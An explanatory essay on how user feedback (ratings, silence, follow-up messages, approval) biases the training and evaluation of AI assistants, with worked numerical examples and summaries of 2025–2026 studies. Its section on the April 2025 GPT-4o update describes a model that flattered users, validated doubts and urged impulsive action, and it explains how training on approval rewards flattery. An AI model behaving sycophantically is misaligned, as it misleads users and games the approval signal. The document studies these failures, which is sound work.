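Most people never rate an answer, and those who do are not typical. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The company gets 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated such ratings with a public dataset in which GPT-4's scores stand in for true quality. The plain average missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the selection. Their statistical model, which groups conversations by topic and estimates response rates for each group, missed by 4 to 13 points when given rough prior information about those rates. Similar models without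 this information missed by 22 to 33 points.

The ratings alone don't show how many users are satisfied. The same 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down could come from 500 satisfied users, of whom 3.2% rate, and 500 dissatisfied ones, of whom 8% do. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get the necessary information from how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. But both figures are the same in the two versions of this example. The company could distinguish the versions by contacting a random sample of the 944 people who left no rating. About 83% of those people would be satisfied in the first version and 51% in the second.

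Silence also distorts what developers learn from written replies, because a good answer can end the conversation. In another constructed example, the assistant gives 100 users a complete answer and 100 similar users a partial one:

| Answer | No reply | Thanks | Complaints | Complaints as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Partial | 10 | 45 | 45 | 50% |

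The complete answer causes fewer than half as many complaints, but looks worse to anyone who reads only the replies. Even if users were assigned answers at random, dropping the silent users would bring this error back, just as keeping only successful runs biases a model of tool outputs. Developers should therefore count silence as a possible reply, though they still won't know whether a silent user was happy or had given up.

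### Training on the next message

A written reply can contain much more information than a rating. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train models on ordinary conversations with SDPO, the method that Guo and colleagues used as a comparison for tool use. It compares the model with itself, once with and once without the user's follow-up message. If x is the conversation so far, y_i the i-th word of the assistant's answer, y_<i the words before it and o the follow-up, each word gets the score

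A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet, requesting a YES or NO answer. The assistant writes YES and then adds that water is wet. The user complains that they had asked for only YES or NO. To compute the scores, the program puts the complaint into the prompt as a future message, and the same model recalculates the probability of each word in its old answer.

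Suppose the comma after YES has a probability of 60% without the complaint in the prompt and 5% with it (these numbers are invented). Its score is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. If the probability of YES itself rises from 80% to 88%, its score is about +0.1. Training makes words with positive scores more probable and words with negative scores less probable when the complaint is not in the prompt, so the model becomes more likely to stop after YES. When a follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the scores stay close to zero and the model hardly changes.

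The researchers trained on about 14,000 conversations from a collection selected for signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Test | Before | After conversations with feedback | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
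| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on hard problems. When the researchers trained it to copy the logged answers, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitation can't explain the gains. Some of these tests may understate the benefit, because language models judge the answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that when a model had fixed a problem only because of user feedback, such judges often preferred the answer without the fix.

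The selected collection contained about 20,000 conversations. The researchers had to leave out about 6,000 that ended after the first answer, so the model learned nothing from users who immediately got what they needed or gave up.

### What the score measures

The score A_i is not an estimate of how users respond to a message. That would be P(o | x, do(y)), whereas the score compares the model's own probabilities for y. Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the two in an appendix. They assume that the model updates its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so that for a whole answer

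log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = log [P(o | x, y) / P(o | x)]

They also assume that users choose follow-ups according to a hidden reward. Under these assumptions, the average score equals the user's reward for the answer minus a normalising term. This term also depends on the answer, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a higher reward.

The researchers call the assumptions idealised, and their example conflicts with the first. Suppose half of the answers the model might give are wordy, and only wordy answers provoke the complaint. Bayes' rule would then raise the probability of a wordy answer, given the complaint, from 50% to 100%. That is a score of +0.7, so training would make wordy answers more common. The real model gives the extra words a negative score because it is prompted to use the future message as guidance, and it treats the complaint as an instruction about what to write.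 The method can therefore work without estimating a message's effect, provided the model correctly infers what the user wanted. It doesn't show how other users would react to the new answer.

A correction from one user may also not apply to the next. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each follow-up into parts and ask whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy each part. If it would, as when the user corrects a factual error, the model changes its default behaviour. If the part is an optional improvement, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, a second component learns when to suggest it. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request, such as one for a poem.

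*NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger causal claim about a similar comparison. It calls the difference between a model's predictions with and without a user's history a causal effect. This is correct for the model's output, because engineers can add or remove the history. But the paper also uses the difference to estimate how much a user's character caused each word in a text the user wrote. In its causal graph, nothing influences both the character and the text, so observational and interventional probabilities are equal by assumption. If a website's template had shaped both a user's old reviews and the new one, the method would attribute the template's effect to the user's preferences.

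### A reply as an effect and as testimony

A user's reply is an effect of the assistant's message, but the assistant can also use it as testimony about the world. Suppose the assistant suggests that a printer is failing because of an old driver, and the user agrees. The agreement shows how people respond to such suggestions, but it may be weak evidence that the driver is at fault, because people often go along with a confident assistant.

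In a constructed example, a user agrees with a true claim 90% of the time and with a false one 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reply is if the claim is true than if it is false, is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Agreement therefore raises the claim's probability from 50% to only 56%. An unprompted mention of the old driver would be better evidence. If its likelihood ratio were 5, it would raise the probability from 50% to 83%.

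The assistant's suggestion affects how much evidence the user's reply provides, just as a leading search query affects how much evidence a result provides. Disagreement is more informative than agreement here. The user rejects a true claim 10% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, so a rejection lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 25%.

As with repeated leading searches, the error grows with each agreement. An assistant that treated three agreements as unprompted statements would reach odds of 125 to 1, when the correct odds are at most about 2.1 to 1. If the assistant saves a note that the user has an old driver, without recording who first said so, its own guess will look in the next chat like a fact the user supplied.

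User testimony is also weak evidence when the user can't check the facts. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models work as customer service agents for 30 simulated days, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customers. Each night, a program trained the agent on the conversations judged successful that day. In some runs, a separate model judged success from how the customer ended the conversation. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent after it had failed. Of the 232 conversations that this judge accepted for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, only 47 had succeeded.

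Over the 30 days, this agent's average score on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. False thanks can't explain the whole fall, because agents trained only on real successes also dropped, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the agents got worse at other work. On airline tasks, the agents that learned from real successes ended at 35%, while those that learned from customers' reactions ended at 2%. Each kind of agent had only three runs.

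Whether a customer's approval indicated success also depended on the task. In conversations from before the training, the judge read the customer's ending as approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval was evidence of failure. This is probably because some airline requests break the rules and the agent should refuse them, and customers dislike being refused. These ratios are rough because the judge found approval in only 34 conversations.

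In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the users knew whether a purchase was right, but some politely thanked the assistant and gave up. One version of the judge counted these conversations as successes, and three of five models collapsed after learning from one to three of them on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models stayed close to those trained on true outcomes, but they had declined by day 60.

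Real customers may be more or less polite than simulated ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, note that current simulators tend to behave like one generic user. One precaution is to combine replies with a check of the result. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next turn as noisy evidence about the agent's previous step and adds it to a reward for verified task completion. This improved average performance across nine kinds of task. The gains came mostly where users' reactions were informative, and performance on some kinds of task got worse.

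### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings contributed to a well-known failure in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

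The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It notes that ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that memories of earlier chats sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

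Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

If chance decided who got the new version, the test had no confounding, and its estimate of the effect on approval may well have been right. The mistake was to treat approval as testimony that the answers were good. Some invented approval rates show the difference:

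| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 80% | 90% |
| Bad advice | 40% | 75% |

Flattery raises approval of both good and bad advice and makes approval less informative, lowering the likelihood ratio for good advice from 2 to 1.2. An assistant that writes plainly gains 40 points of approval by improving bad advice, but one that flatters gains only 15, so training on approval rewards the flattering assistant less for improving its advice.

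OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A brief test can't show how people behave once they are used to constant praise, because their reactions then depend on the assistant's whole policy, just as the bakery customers' reactions depended on the bakery's whole policy.

### Randomised replies, recorded probabilities and holdout groups

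Developers can avoid much of this confounding by having the assistant choose randomly between two acceptable replies, such as one with an apology and one without, and record the choice. In the apology example, detecting the difference between 25% and 30% with 80% probability takes about 1,250 conversations in each group. That is easy for a large service but hard for a company studying a rare kind of request.

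Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to judges at random, so that people don't judge only answers to their own questions. They also suggest asking judges for their reasons and showing them pairs of answers that differ in a single quality. To test whether an assistant changes users' views, researchers could ask a random half of users for their opinion before the assistant gives its own, and the other half afterwards. If, hypothetically, 40% of the first group and 70% of the second accepted a claim, the assistant would account for 30 percentage points of the agreement.

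A language model draws its words at random, so if the word probabilities are recorded, researchers could in principle use inverse-probability weighting to analyze ordinary logs like experiments. Kleine Buening and colleagues couldn't do this because their logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answers didn't include word probabilities. They used an approximation that they acknowledge is biased.

Even when the probabilities are known, weighting whole messages rarely works. If a new model gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability 10% higher than the old one did, that answer gets a weight of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. It is more practical to randomise a few larger choices, such as which model answers or whether it asks a question first, and record the probability of each.

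To measure slow effects, developers need a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old version for months while everyone else gets the updates. They should assign users rather than single conversations, because habits and saved memories carry over from one chat to the next. If colleagues share answers, it is safer to assign whole teams. Developers should also compare outcomes other than approval, such as whether advice turned out to be right, since a flattering assistant might get higher approval for months.

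After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add a test phase for users who volunteer. Volunteers can report problems that the company's own tests miss. But they choose to take part, so their average opinion may differ from other users' for the same reason that the ratings of A's and B's users did.
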